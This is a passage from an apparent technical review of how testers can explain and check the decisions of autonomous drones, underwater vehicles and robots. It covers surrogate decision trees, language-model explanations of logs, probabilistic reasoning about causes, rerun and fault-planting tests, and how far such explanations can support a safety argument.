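The researchers divided the participants into three groups of seven. One group received every possible reason in detail, another received only the most likely reason in detail, and the third received every possible reason in brief. For example, one detailed reason for the vehicle's upward spiral was that it was taking a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the quality of its data. The brief version mentioned only the GPS fix.

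All three groups watched videos of the same three missions, in which an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling down, why it is spiralling up and why it is not going to a target. They rated the explanations from 1 to 7 after each video and filled in a questionnaire about trust at the end.

| Average rating | All reasons, detailed | One reason, detailed | All reasons, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
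| Helped me understand what they were doing | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Both of these combined | 5.31 | 5.00 | 5.86 |
| Worth reading | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Satisfaction | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Trust (out of 100) | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |

The group given several brief reasons did best on every measure except trust, but the groups differed significantly only in their understanding ratings. On these, that group scored higher than each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that experts may find extra detail redundant or tiring. They contrast this with an earlier study of song recommendations, in which people with no special training did best when given every reason in full detail.

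The group that received one reason had trouble with the second video, where the most likely reason changed between the first answer and the second, so the answers this group saw contradicted each other. The other groups had seen both reasons from the start. Even so, the one-reason group's ratings for how the vehicles work rose over the three videos and ended as the highest of the three groups.

The evidence is weaker than the significance tests make it look. Participants rated how much the explanations helped them understand, but nobody checked whether they had understood correctly. The tests also seem to treat each person's three ratings as coming from three different people. The test statistic for the combined rating is 17.8, which three groups of seven could barely reach even if their scores did not overlap at all. The spread of the scores shows that they overlapped.

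Still, testers have their own use for the full list, because they can test each reason on it next. It is less clear whether they want it in brief, since a tester who is new to a vehicle may need details that these experts could do without.

### Learning the tree from data

A tree written by an expert needs updating whenever the developers add a behaviour. The same Heriot-Watt and SeeByte collaboration instead trained a tree on data in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022). Their program records the vehicle's state, such as its battery level and current objective, and the behaviour it is carrying out.

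A standard training algorithm then looks for the question about the state that best separates the behaviours. If the vehicle was avoiding an obstacle in nearly every record in which it had found one, and in hardly any of the others, "Was an obstacle found?" would be a good first question. The algorithm repeats the search within each branch until more questions bring little improvement. The result is a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the system's decisions.

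To explain a moment in the mission, the program follows the answers down the tree until it reaches a behaviour. It stores the behaviour, the cause and the time as a set, such as "obstacle avoidance, obstacle found, 10:42". Another program turns the set into a sentence, such as "The vehicle changed course at 10:42 to avoid an obstacle." A tester can also change one answer in the tree and follow the new path to see what would have happened instead.

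*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) measured how well such a tree imitates a vehicle. The data were 5,056 moments recorded from ten simulated missions in which two robot boats worked together. The tree used five facts about a boat's state to predict which of six behaviours the boat was carrying out. It was right about 90 per cent of the time, as was a neural network, which would have been much harder to read. Averaged over the six behaviours, the tree's figure was 85 per cent, so it tended to do worse on the rarer ones.

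In a trial with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, the tree was right for 99 per cent of 1,331 moments. It may have done better than in simulation partly because the boats never had to hold position, one of the behaviours it had confused with others there.

These percentages measure how well the tree matches what the boats did, not how well it matches their reasons. One error shows what a tester would see when the tree is wrong. A boat had begun its survey, but the value recording its progress did not show this, so the tree predicted that the boat was in transit. The program wrote, "USV Philos is moving towards the objective area to perform a survey." The sentence is wrong, but it is fluent and gives a sensible purpose.

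The researchers also calculated how much each of the five facts contributed to the prediction. Their figures for this false explanation are identical to those for a correct one earlier in the same mission, so a tester could not have used them to detect the error either.

Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that their five facts left out some internal state of the software. They had used an expert's account of how the boat selects a behaviour to help choose the facts, so even a learned tree can depend on what an expert thinks is important.

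### One log line, two sentences

Take the circling drone that began to orbit at 14:02, with 19 per cent of its battery left after 30 minutes of searching, and suppose its log also gives a wind speed of 9 metres per second. A surrogate tree trained on earlier flights leads to "orbit" through the condition that the battery is below 20 per cent. A template could produce this:

> At 14:02 the drone changed from searching to orbiting because its battery was below 20 per cent.

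A freer writer, human or machine, might produce this:

> The drone was low on power after flying in strong winds for half an hour, so at 14:02 it stopped searching and circled to save energy before returning home.

| Phrase in the freer sentence | What supports it |
|---|---|
| "for half an hour" | The search time in the log |
| "low on power, so" | The battery level in the log, and the surrogate tree |
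| "battling strong winds" | A wind speed, but nothing that connects the wind with the battery |
| "to save energy" | Nothing |
| "before heading home" | Nothing |

The freer sentence is easier to remember, and all of it could be true. But a tester who believes it may blame the wind and wait for a calmer day, when the real problem is an old battery. The range crew may also expect the drone to return even though it has no instruction to do so.

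The template sentence can also be wrong, because the reason it gives comes from the tree. If somebody had aborted the mission at 14:02, the drone would have orbited for that reason, but the template would still have given the low battery as the cause. A more careful template would separate the observation from the inference: "The battery was at 19 per cent. In earlier flights, the drone usually orbited when its battery was below 20 per cent."

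### What a language model adds

Gavriilidis's thesis, *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, compares templates with language models as ways of writing causal, counterfactual and contrastive explanations. For the circling drone, a causal explanation would be that its battery was low. A counterfactual one would be that the drone would have kept searching if its battery had been at 40 per cent. A contrastive one might be that the drone orbited instead of surveying because it had not registered a target. The thesis finds that surrogate models and language models both approximate a vehicle's autonomy satisfactorily.

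In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree on an agent's observed behaviour. They then give the path through the tree to a language model, which writes the explanation. Their main test is a simulated rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They had programmed both agents, so they knew the real reasons for each move.

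Ambiguous cases are the most useful to a tester. For example, the engineer might move east either to explore new rooms or to clear rubble. When the agents were exploring, the language model GPT-4 identified this strategy in 90 per cent of 20 cases if it was given the path through the tree. If it was given examples of the agent's states and actions instead, it was never right, because its answers relied on the assumption that an agent in a rescue would go for the rubble. Some agents ignored the victims and followed a fixed route. GPT-4 recognised this in 80 per cent of cases with the path and 5 per cent with the examples.

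GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model may make better use of the examples. Testers should still expect this mistake, since a drone with a fault may not be doing what its mission suggests.

Even with the path, the explanations were much better on the agent's general strategy than on particulars. In the ambiguous exploring cases, only 35 per cent of them gave the agent's destination correctly. "It is exploring" was usually right, but a tester should have doubted "it is exploring to reach room 7".

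Zhang and colleagues also compared the language model's text with a template that wrote out the same path. Their 29 participants clearly preferred the language model's text and predicted the agent's next action more accurately with it, with odds of a correct prediction at least four times as high. (The paper's main text and appendix assign the exact figures to different comparisons.) Unlike the templates, the language model's text sometimes contained invented facts, which participants could not reliably detect. Some participants said that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much as one that did, or more.

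The text that people found more useful could also mislead them without their noticing. A display for testers could show the template version of the path directly beneath the language model's sentence, which would make it much easier to spot any reason the model had added.

Another precaution is to give the language model a finished account and ask it only to reword that account. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, with a robot that helped a person inspect computer parts. Their system stores each run in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. It compares runs by their duration, cost and number of tasks, and labels a value typical if it lies in the shortest range that holds a chosen share of past values. If that share were 80 per cent and eight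 out of ten runs had taken between four and five minutes, a nine-minute run would be atypical.

The language model's versions were shorter and clearer than the originals and scored as close to them in meaning on an automatic measure of similarity. But such a measure can miss an error that matters to a tester. "The drone orbited because its battery was low" and "the drone orbited although its battery was low" differ by one word and would probably score as very similar.

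### Answering the question the tester asked

The right sentence also depends on the question, and three different answers can be true at the same moment. If a tester asks when the drone orbits, the answer is a list of all four triggers. If the tester asks why it is orbiting now, the answer is the low battery. If the tester asks why it isn't surveying, the answer may be that it has not registered a target.

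Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers general and targeted questions about a robot's controller. It works with controllers that follow written conditions and those that learned by trial and error, including neural networks. Hayes and Shah point out that people who can read a robot's control code may still not understand its behaviour, or may struggle to find the part that concerns them. Their system uses fixed language templates, which Zhang and colleagues think limit what it can express.

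Eris and Wagner (2025), in *Revolutionizing Validation and Verification*, propose a chatbot that would answer testers' questions about self-driving cars. They have published only a plan for their studies, so there are no trial results yet. Their invented sample answer explains why a car braked late in an emergency. The laser scanner misidentified an object, and the software that combines the sensor data gave the scanner priority over the camera, which had identified it correctly. The answer also gives the scanner's confidence (80 per cent), the camera's (90 per cent), the delay (300 milliseconds) and the distance to the car ahead (1 metre instead of the expected 2).

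This is close to what a tester needs, because it identifies a component and gives figures to check. However, the sample also includes the claim that the software favoured the scanner to reduce false alarms in cities, which a tester couldn't establish from the listed values. The figures are also inconsistent. In Eris and Wagner's scenario, the car is travelling at 40 kilometres per hour, so it would cover about 3.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. If it then braked as planned, it would hit the car ahead instead of stopping a metre short. The error is harmless in an invented sample, but a tester could use the same arithmetic to catch a real chatbot's mistake.

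### Turning a whole log into a narrative

In *Robotic Journaling*, Ho, Morrell and colleagues (2025) translated logs by hand. The logs came from a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory whose robots explored mines, caves and tunnels for a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The logs covered 151 days of field tests and mixed the robots' status messages with the operators' notes.

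The researchers collected the logs and worked with the operators and engineers on a codebook of technical terms. "LO front end", for example, means the software that estimates a robot's position from laser scans. They used the codebook to translate the entries into plain language, then analysed the result. At first they translated line by line, but the text was stilted and fragmented, so they switched to paragraphs that combined several entries and emphasised what the events meant for the team. The 536 pages of logs became 228 pages of narrative.

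Ho and colleagues show one passage before and after this treatment. In the log, the operators' map display freezes, and they disable one of its features. They wonder whether the processor is overloaded, and they note that part of the mapping system has crashed on the base station. The narrative keeps the frozen display and the suspicion about the processor. It adds that the team disabled the feature "to fix it", a reasonable guess, but leaves out the crash.

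Ho and colleagues wanted to study trust between people and robots, and the crash may not matter for that, but a tester would probably want to know about it first. The researchers plan to automate the work with a language model whose statements readers can trace back to the log. Readers could then spot an added purpose, but not an omission, because an omission leaves no statement to trace. To find omissions, a tester has to start from the log, for instance by listing every error and warning and checking that each appears in the narrative.

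### How accurately do language models read robot logs?

Several tools now give the log directly to a language model. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a chat system for robots that run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework. The system uses log messages to explain errors and the robot's status. It also preprocesses the sensor data so that the model can connect odd readings with failures.

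In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), researchers made a sensor fail in each of seven simulated drone flights, and a language model detected the problem in all seven logs. Since every log contained a failure, the test could not measure the rate of false alarms. The model's wording could also mislead. Its report on the failed airspeed sensor referred to "issues with controlling the airspeed", which might lead a developer to check the flight controller instead of the sensor.

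In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), language models correctly answered 97.9 per cent of questions about how a robot's software fits together. But nearly all of the 300 wrong answers concerned whether messages could pass between parts of the software. When messages could pass only through one particular channel, the models were wrong 293 times out of 963, or about 30 per cent of the time. A tester who asked that kind of question would get much less reliable answers than average. Knowing how the parts connect also does not explain why a robot stopped.

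The most useful comparison for testers comes from *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), which looks for logic flaws in open-source drone autopilots. The researchers gave a language model 50 logs, half from flights in which a flaw had appeared. In one version of the test, the model also received a specific suspicion to check, proposed by another part of the tool.

| | Flawed flights found (of 25) | Normal flights wrongly flagged (of 25) |
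|---|---|---|
| With a specific suspicion | 19 | 3 |
| Without one | 18 | 11 |

The suspicion hardly changed how many flaws the model found, but it removed most of the false alarms. The test measured whether the model detected a flaw, so it does not show how often a written reason would be right. But it suggests that a tester will probably get a more reliable answer by asking whether the log supports a low battery as the trigger than by pasting in the log and asking what went wrong.

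## How far can an explanation inferred from behaviour be trusted?

A drone can do the same thing for different reasons, and watching it more carefully does not always reveal which one caused it. For example, when a searching CUSTD drone begins to orbit, a tester who can see only its behaviour can at best work out how probable each of the four possible triggers is.

Homaifar and colleagues write that only one change of mode has several possible triggers, but their table contains two such changes. A drone that is surveying a target can also begin to orbit because the survey is complete, the battery is low or somebody has aborted the mission. For the change from searching to orbiting, the only distinction they report making is between a completed search and a timeout, for which they used a classifier.

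### Four reasons to circle

Suppose the team knows why drones began to orbit on earlier flights. In this invented example, the search was complete in 70 per cent of cases, time had run out in 20 per cent, the battery was low in 8 per cent, and somebody had aborted the mission in 2 per cent. These percentages are the prior probabilities, which the tester starts from before looking at the new flight.

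Now a drone begins to orbit, and the map shows that it has covered only part of its area. If the drone had completed its search, the map would show partial coverage in perhaps 5 per cent of cases, when the drone's software had counted a strip that the camera missed. Under each of the other causes, the map would show partial coverage in 90 per cent of cases. The tester multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, then divides each product by their sum, 0.305.

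| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a partly searched area | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search complete | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Time ran out | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.59 |
| Battery low | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.24 |
| Mission aborted | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.06 |

The most likely explanation is that time ran out, but it would be wrong about four times in ten. A classifier that could choose only between a completed search and a timeout would overstate the timeout's probability at 84 per cent, because it would divide all the probability between those two causes.

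The result also depends on the priors, which may not suit a test. If the team is deliberately flying old batteries, a low battery might account for 20 per cent of orbits and a timeout for 8. With the same map, a low battery then becomes the best explanation instead of a timeout.

Checking when the drone began to orbit would help the tester separate the last three causes. If the time limit is 45 minutes and the drone began to orbit within a few seconds of it, the tester might judge that timing to be 95 per cent likely under a timeout and 2 per cent likely under the other causes. The probability of a timeout then rises from 59 to about 99 per cent. More map data cannot separate the three causes, because a partly searched area is equally likely under each of them. A longer recording of the circle would not help either if the drone flies the same circle whatever the cause.

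If the drone began to orbit after only 30 minutes, the timeout is no longer a possible explanation. A low battery is then the best explanation, at 58 per cent, and the tester needs a battery reading to confirm this. DIPT's telemetry may not include one, since the examples Homaifar and colleagues list are location, heading, heading rate and airspeed. To confirm an aborted mission, the tester would need a record of the commands sent to the drone.

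Researchers in fault diagnosis have defined this limit formally. A system is not diagnosable under the definition in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) if a faulty run and a fault-free run could still leave the same trace, however long the observer waits after the fault. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system isolatable if an observer can identify the type of fault within a limited number of events. A test team can apply the same idea before a flight by checking which recorded measurement would differ between each pair of triggers. If none would, the team has to record something else or accept that it can't tell which of the two triggers caused a change of mode.

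### The right action for the wrong reason

A surrogate model can reproduce every action in the data and still follow the wrong rule. Suppose the drone's real rule is to orbit when its battery falls below 20 per cent. A new battery loses two percentage points a minute, so on every recorded flight the drone begins to orbit after 40 minutes. A surrogate with the rule "orbit after 40 minutes" matches the drone perfectly on those flights. If the team then fits an old battery that loses four points a minute, the drone begins to orbit after 20 minutes, but the surrogate predicts that it will keep searching for another 20.

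The team would not have found the problem by checking the surrogate's fidelity, the usual measure. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original system choose the same action. On the new batteries, that figure is 100 per cent. Testers can confuse this with the fidelity of a simulation, which *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes as how accurately the simulation represents the physical world. A surrogate can have high fidelity to a drone in a high-fidelity simulator and still give the wrong reason for everything the drone does.

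*ReasonX* (2026) gives a small example from outside robotics. In predicting whether people had high incomes, a surrogate decision tree agreed with a more complex model on 92.1 per cent of new cases. The researchers compared it with another tree trained for the same task. Both trees correctly predicted that one person had a high income, and both used the person's capital gains, but one also used age and the other education.

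Two systems can agree much more on their answers than on their reasons for them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model with open internals can stand in for a closed one. The researchers gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and measured how strongly each model favoured its answer. To find what the answer depended on, they then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how far the answer shifted. For a typical pair of models, one model's answers accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the other's answers, but its shifts accounted for only 45 per cent of the variation in the other's shifts. When an open model stood in for a closed one, the figures were 67 and 40 per cent. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on the shifts fell to 17 per cent.

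Some of the agreement on answers arose because both models got the question right. For questions whose correct answer was yes, the figures were 50 per cent for answers and 43 per cent for shifts, and the gap disappeared for the rest. A similar effect makes surrogates of drones that spend most of a flight searching look more accurate than they are, so a team should measure agreement around mode changes.

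Chlenski and colleagues also found that internal measurements can mislead. Attention patterns, which show how much weight a language model gives each part of a text, were very similar across the open models but almost useless for predicting which sentences would change an answer. A tester who can read a drone's internal log still has to check that the logged quantity affects the drone's decisions.

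Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found another weakness in surrogates of neural networks that predict numbers. Some matched their network closely but missed whatever made it more accurate than simpler models. In several cases they predicted the real data less accurately than a plain linear model trained directly on that data. A surrogate of a drone could likewise copy the drone's routine decisions but miss the unusual ones that a tester most wants to understand.

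A good surrogate should also copy the system's mistakes, because one that made better decisions than a faulty drone would hide the fault. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) therefore separates fidelity from accuracy about the real world, and stresses that fidelity depends on where it is measured. A test team needs to check separately whether the surrogate matches the drone and whether the drone's picture of the world matches the truth data.

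### Missing modes, rare events and new software

The probabilities in the table above add up to one only because the tester assumed that the list of causes was complete. Suppose the drone also circles when it has lost its radio link, and that this accounts for 5 per cent of orbits. If a lost link is as likely as a timeout to leave the area partly searched, its updated probability is about 13 per cent, not the zero implied by the four-cause table. That is more than twice the probability of an aborted mission.

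DIPT has the same weakness, because its state machine began as what Homaifar and colleagues call an "educated guess". A tool that has only four modes will label a fifth as one of those four. Showing how well the best answer fits would help. If the lost-link circle is half the normal size, for example, it may fit all four modes badly, and a tester who sees this could notice that something is missing.

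Testing alone cannot prove that no mode is missing, as Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has 50 inputs, a system could match its specification for 50 inputs and depart from it on the next. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about what might be hidden. Traditionally, testers assume a limit on the number of extra states, but every yes-or-no variable added to the software may double that number, and there are soon too many tests to run.

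Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that every hidden state lies within a few steps of a state the tester knows how to reach. They prove that, under this assumption, two established ways of generating tests will find any departure from the specification. The assumption suits a drone better, since a forgotten mode is probably only an event or two away from an ordinary one. But with ten possible events, there are 1,000 sequences of three events to try from each known mode. The proof also covers only systems that always respond identically to the same inputs, which excludes a drone in gusty wind.

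Rare events cause a different problem because a recording contains few of them. If 2 per cent of orbits follow an aborted mission, 200 recorded orbits include about four such cases. A tool that recognises an abort only half the time would still get all four right one time in sixteen. According to the 2025 paper *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, methods that vary a surrogate's inputs can create impossible combinations, and the resulting explanation may describe the surrogate's own errors instead of the system. For example, a surrogate would predict what the drone would do with an empty battery one minute after take-off, but no recorded flight would support the prediction.

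Porter and colleagues give an example of an explanation that fits a car's behaviour everywhere it has been tested but fails elsewhere. In many places the ground rises at the edge of a road, at a kerb or a bank. A car trained in such places may learn to detect the rise, and its behaviour there will fit the explanation that it detects the road's edge. At a cliff the ground doesn't rise, so the car would drive over the edge.

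A software update can make a correct explanation wrong. If the developers raise the drone's battery threshold from 20 to 30 per cent, a surrogate of the old version will attribute the orbiting to another cause whenever the drone orbits at 25 per cent. The effect of retraining a detector is harder to notice, because retraining can change what the detector relies on without changing its results in the standard tests. A team should record which software version each explanation applies to, and repeat its checks after every update.

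### Comparing, then predicting

The most direct check is to run the tool on a system whose software the team can read, then compare each inferred mode and trigger with the real one. This can show which causes the tool confuses if the team reports the results for each cause separately. Homaifar and colleagues had the chance to make this comparison with CUSTD. But the comparison covers only the modes and faults that occurred in those runs.

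Without that access, a team can test the explanation by using it to predict runs that were not used to build it. Porter and colleagues advise testers to look for runs that could prove the explanation wrong, especially ones for which rival explanations predict different results. For the drone that orbits at 20 per cent battery, a 30-minute flight on the old battery is such a run, because the battery rule predicts that the drone will be orbiting by the end, while the 40-minute rule predicts that it will still be searching. The same flight on a new battery would not distinguish the rules, because both predict that the drone will still be searching.

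They also want testers to take unpredicted success as seriously as failure. If a drone finds a target that it should have missed according to the explanation, that success is evidence against the explanation. Even a long run of correct predictions does not prove that the explanation gives the right reason. A drone that responds to battery voltage instead of the percentage of charge left might behave the same on both batteries but differently on a cold morning.

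Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested written explanations by whether they predicted crashes. Their program searched for readable descriptions of the events that make a simulated car crash, such as an oncoming car speeding up at some point in the first two seconds. It then generated new runs that fitted each description and kept the descriptions that led to likely crashes. In left-turn scenarios, the best descriptions produced at least ten times as many failures as a standard method already biased towards finding them.

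That is strong evidence that a description picks out dangerous conditions, but the descriptions cover only outside events, such as what other drivers do, so it is not evidence of what went wrong inside the car. The car might have failed to detect the oncoming vehicle, or detected it and misjudged its speed.

### Removing the supposed cause

A stronger check is to rerun the scenario without the supposed cause. If the drone no longer orbits when the team gives it a full battery and changes nothing else, the low battery made a difference. If it still orbits, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose that in the original run the battery fell below 20 per cent just as the time limit expired. With a full battery the drone would still orbit because of the timeout, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the battery was irrelevant.

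In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of cause that this test can confuse. A sufficient set of causes is a smallest set that reproduces the failure when everything else is removed. A necessary set is a smallest set whose removal prevents the failure. In their example, a simulated car hits an obstacle on a crowded track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to cause the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. The crash therefore still happens if only obstacle 3 is removed, but removing both 1 and 3 prevents it.

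They also measure each obstacle's responsibility, which is one divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains it. For obstacle 3, that set consists of obstacles 1 and 3, so its responsibility is a half. The drone's low battery and timeout would each score a half too, which describes the flight better than blaming either one alone.

With 15 to 19 obstacles, the researchers' guided search needed between about 50 and 2,300 simulation runs to find a necessary set, depending on the track. Trying sets in order of size took more runs in every setting. Their method changes the car's surroundings without using information from inside its controller, so it can identify the obstacles that mattered but not how the controller misjudged them. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) changes the system's actions instead. In a simulated F-16, this approach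 identified the decision to lower the nose as the reason the aircraft did not reach its altitude in time, but an engineer would still have to find out why the autopilot lowered it.

Chance can also make a wrong explanation look right. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) accounts for this in a test of AI agents that do office work for a simulated retailer. When an agent fails a task, another model diagnoses the failure by choosing one step and proposing a different action. The program restores the situation before that step and runs the agent five times with the new action and five times with the original one. It subtracts the original action's success rate from the new action's, so the diagnosis gets no credit for successes that would have happened anyway. On 62 failures, the highest-scoring model improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

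Drone testers need the same control. If a drone orbits early in eight of ten unchanged reruns and in two of ten with a full battery, the battery accounts for a difference of six in ten. Without the unchanged reruns, the tester would not know that two in ten flights do not orbit early even when nothing is changed. Canale and Soulis also warn that a successful repair may not identify the earliest cause. A full battery would keep the drone searching even if the original fault was a bent propeller that drained the battery too fast.

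All of this requires a scenario that the team can replay. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on autonomous heavy vehicles, avoids that requirement by ranking the possible causes of an incident from its recording. The ranking can guide an investigation, but nobody has yet removed the top-ranked cause to see what happens.

Porter and colleagues describe a further difficulty with simulators. Every simulator leaves something out, and a team can tell whether the omission matters only if it knows what the system responds to. With a sealed system, that is what the team is trying to find out. For example, if the simulator draws all grass in the same colour, the team cannot learn from reruns that the drone's detector depends on the colour of the grass.

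### Planting faults

A team that plants a fault in a model knows the right explanation in advance. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients and made 24 copies with planted faults. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. The language model GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times. It could submit invented patients and read the predictions, but it could not look inside the models.

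GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It missed only the smallest reversed effect, in all three runs that tested it. It also wrote formulas that accounted, on average, for 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions, though a typical formula had 128 terms.

The false alarms are more worrying for a tester. Of 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of those described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. When a model was flawed, the planted flaw was nearly always the first problem on the list. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also produced a list, and in 11 of those the researchers could not find the first problem in the model. A tester who did not know which models were flawed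 could not have relied on the first problem listed.

The high detection rate also has limited meaning, because the instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for. A short program written to find those three kinds caught all 24. Neither result shows how many unexpected faults an auditor would find. Drones are also harder to audit. A clinical model answers a query about one patient immediately, but a drone's response may depend on the whole flight so far.

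The people who plant faults to test a tool like DIPT should not be the people who built it. The testers could make the battery sensor read ten points too high, leave the drone stuck in its search mode or delay the abort command, and mix the faulty runs with normal ones. This would show how often the tool identifies the real fault and how often it reports one that does not exist. The results would cover only faults that somebody thought of planting.

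### Giving several causes, or none

A display that showed only "time ran out" for the circling drone would hide the 41 per cent chance that this explanation is wrong. The two most probable causes would include the right one 83 per cent of the time, and if the display showed both, the tester would know to check the clock or the battery next. If the tool names a cause only when its probability is above 80 per cent, it should name none here and list the missing measurements instead.

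The probabilities are useful only if they are accurate. As with the fuzzy engine's scores, a team has to check them by counting, for example, how many of the explanations given at about 60 per cent were right. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra estimated whether relationships it found in the models would hold in later patients, and its probabilities were a weak guide. Given one relationship that held and one that did not, it would have rated the one that held higher about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

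Zhang and colleagues built a simple form of refusal into their system, which explains an agent's action only if the surrogate tree chose the same action. This stops the system from explaining something the agent did not do. The check would not have helped with the drone on new batteries, where the surrogate chose the same action as the drone every time but for the wrong reason. A team should also report how often a tool refuses, because a tool that explains only the ten easiest flights in a hundred could have a perfect record.

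### From an open system to a closed one

Homaifar and colleagues say that access to CUSTD's logic "ensured" their method could be applied to other surveillance and reconnaissance drones. That claim is too strong, because a successful trial on CUSTD would show only that the method can work on one system. Their experience suggests that moving the method to another system takes effort, since they had to retune the number of training examples, the number of iterations and the size of the rule set for different groups of drones.

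Physical laws don't determine how a drone makes decisions, so two drones with the same wings and the same mission can decide in entirely different ways. The procedure for training DIPT could carry over to a sealed commercial drone, but the list of modes, the trained rules and any accuracy figure would not, unless someone showed that the new drone worked similarly.

Search drones share many constraints, since they all have limited batteries, search areas and some way of handling a lost link. A team could therefore start with CUSTD's modes and expect to be partly right. The constraints make some kind of low-battery rule likely, but they don't determine its threshold or what the drone does next. One drone might orbit, another return home and a third land where it is.

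Chlenski and colleagues advise testing a surrogate for the specific kind of claim it will be used to support, because their models agreed more on answers than on the factors behind them. To support a claim about which mode a closed drone will enter next, testers need a surrogate that has predicted its modes correctly. To support a claim that the battery caused the change, they need flights in which they varied the battery and kept everything else the same. They can do both without opening the software if the supplier lets them fly the drone freely or provides a simulator.

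A better test of transfer would use several open drones from different makers and treat each one as closed. One group would build explanations from only the telemetry and scenario data, and another would score them against the internal logs. If the tool did well on nearly all the drones, a buyer would have some reason to expect it to work on a new one. If its accuracy ranged from 50 to 95 per cent, success on CUSTD would be weak evidence that it would work on a new drone.

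### What weight it can bear in a safety argument

An inferred explanation is most useful for deciding what to test, which requires little certainty because a wrong guess wastes only a few runs. Blaming a particular incident on a low battery requires stronger evidence, ideally reruns in which the early orbit disappears when the battery is full. Claiming that the drone will be safe in untried conditions requires far more evidence than any one of these checks can provide.

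Suppose a team wants to show that a drone always stops searching when its battery is low. The team flies 300 varied runs with a low battery, and the drone stops every time. If future flights resemble those runs, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, even without an explanation of why the drone stops. The team needs the explanation to judge whether future flights will resemble those runs. If only the battery level affects the decision, the result should hold for long and short flights alike. If the drone is responding to its flight time instead, and all 300 runs used new batteries, the runs are almost no evidence of what it will do with an old one.

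Porter and colleagues add that understanding how a system decides provides only part of the evidence, and testing has to provide the rest. A sensible strategy can still fail because the developers implemented it badly or did not train the system well enough. A wrong explanation does more damage in this evidence than in a single fault report, because it can make a large set of tests look relevant to conditions they never covered.

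Explanations also do not replace the figures that a safety standard may demand, because an account of why a car brakes does not show that it brakes often enough. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on self-driving cars and concluded that explainable AI is essential for making them safe and trustworthy, but not sufficient. They note that ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a car's functions are inadequate for the situation, requires a measurable target for each hazard but does not define those targets for AI.

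An explanation can be trusted more as a reason to withhold approval than as a reason to grant it. Porter and colleagues note that it takes much less evidence to show that a system will fail than to show that it will succeed. If reruns show that a car finds the edge of the road only by its painted lines, testers don't need 300 runs on unmarked gravel roads to decide that it should not drive on them.

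## Do explanations help people find faults?

A correct explanation doesn't help a tester who misreads it or accepts it without checking. Researchers measure four effects of explanations: whether people like the explanation, whether they trust the system, whether they can predict its behaviour, and whether they can find its faults. An explanation can do well on the first three without helping people find faults. Suppose a drone mistakes a ball for a person and starts following it, and the display gives "tracking a person" as the reason. A tester may find the message clear, trust the drone more because of it, and correctly predict that the drone will keep following the object, without noticing the mistake.

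Testers need to predict behaviour and find faults. The other two outcomes are easier to measure with a questionnaire, and some studies measure only those, including the trial of explanation styles for underwater vehicles. A rise in trust is also hard to interpret, since it is welcome if the system deserves it and harmful if it doesn't.

### Can people check a robot's rules by reading them?

A formal specification states in logic what a system must and must not do. For example, it might require a robot never to enter a danger zone and to reach a flag within 30 steps. Researchers often recommend such specifications, claiming that people can read them and check the robot's behaviour in advance. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from the previous decade that made this claim for temporal logic, which describes how events unfold over time. None of the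 papers had tested the claim on people.

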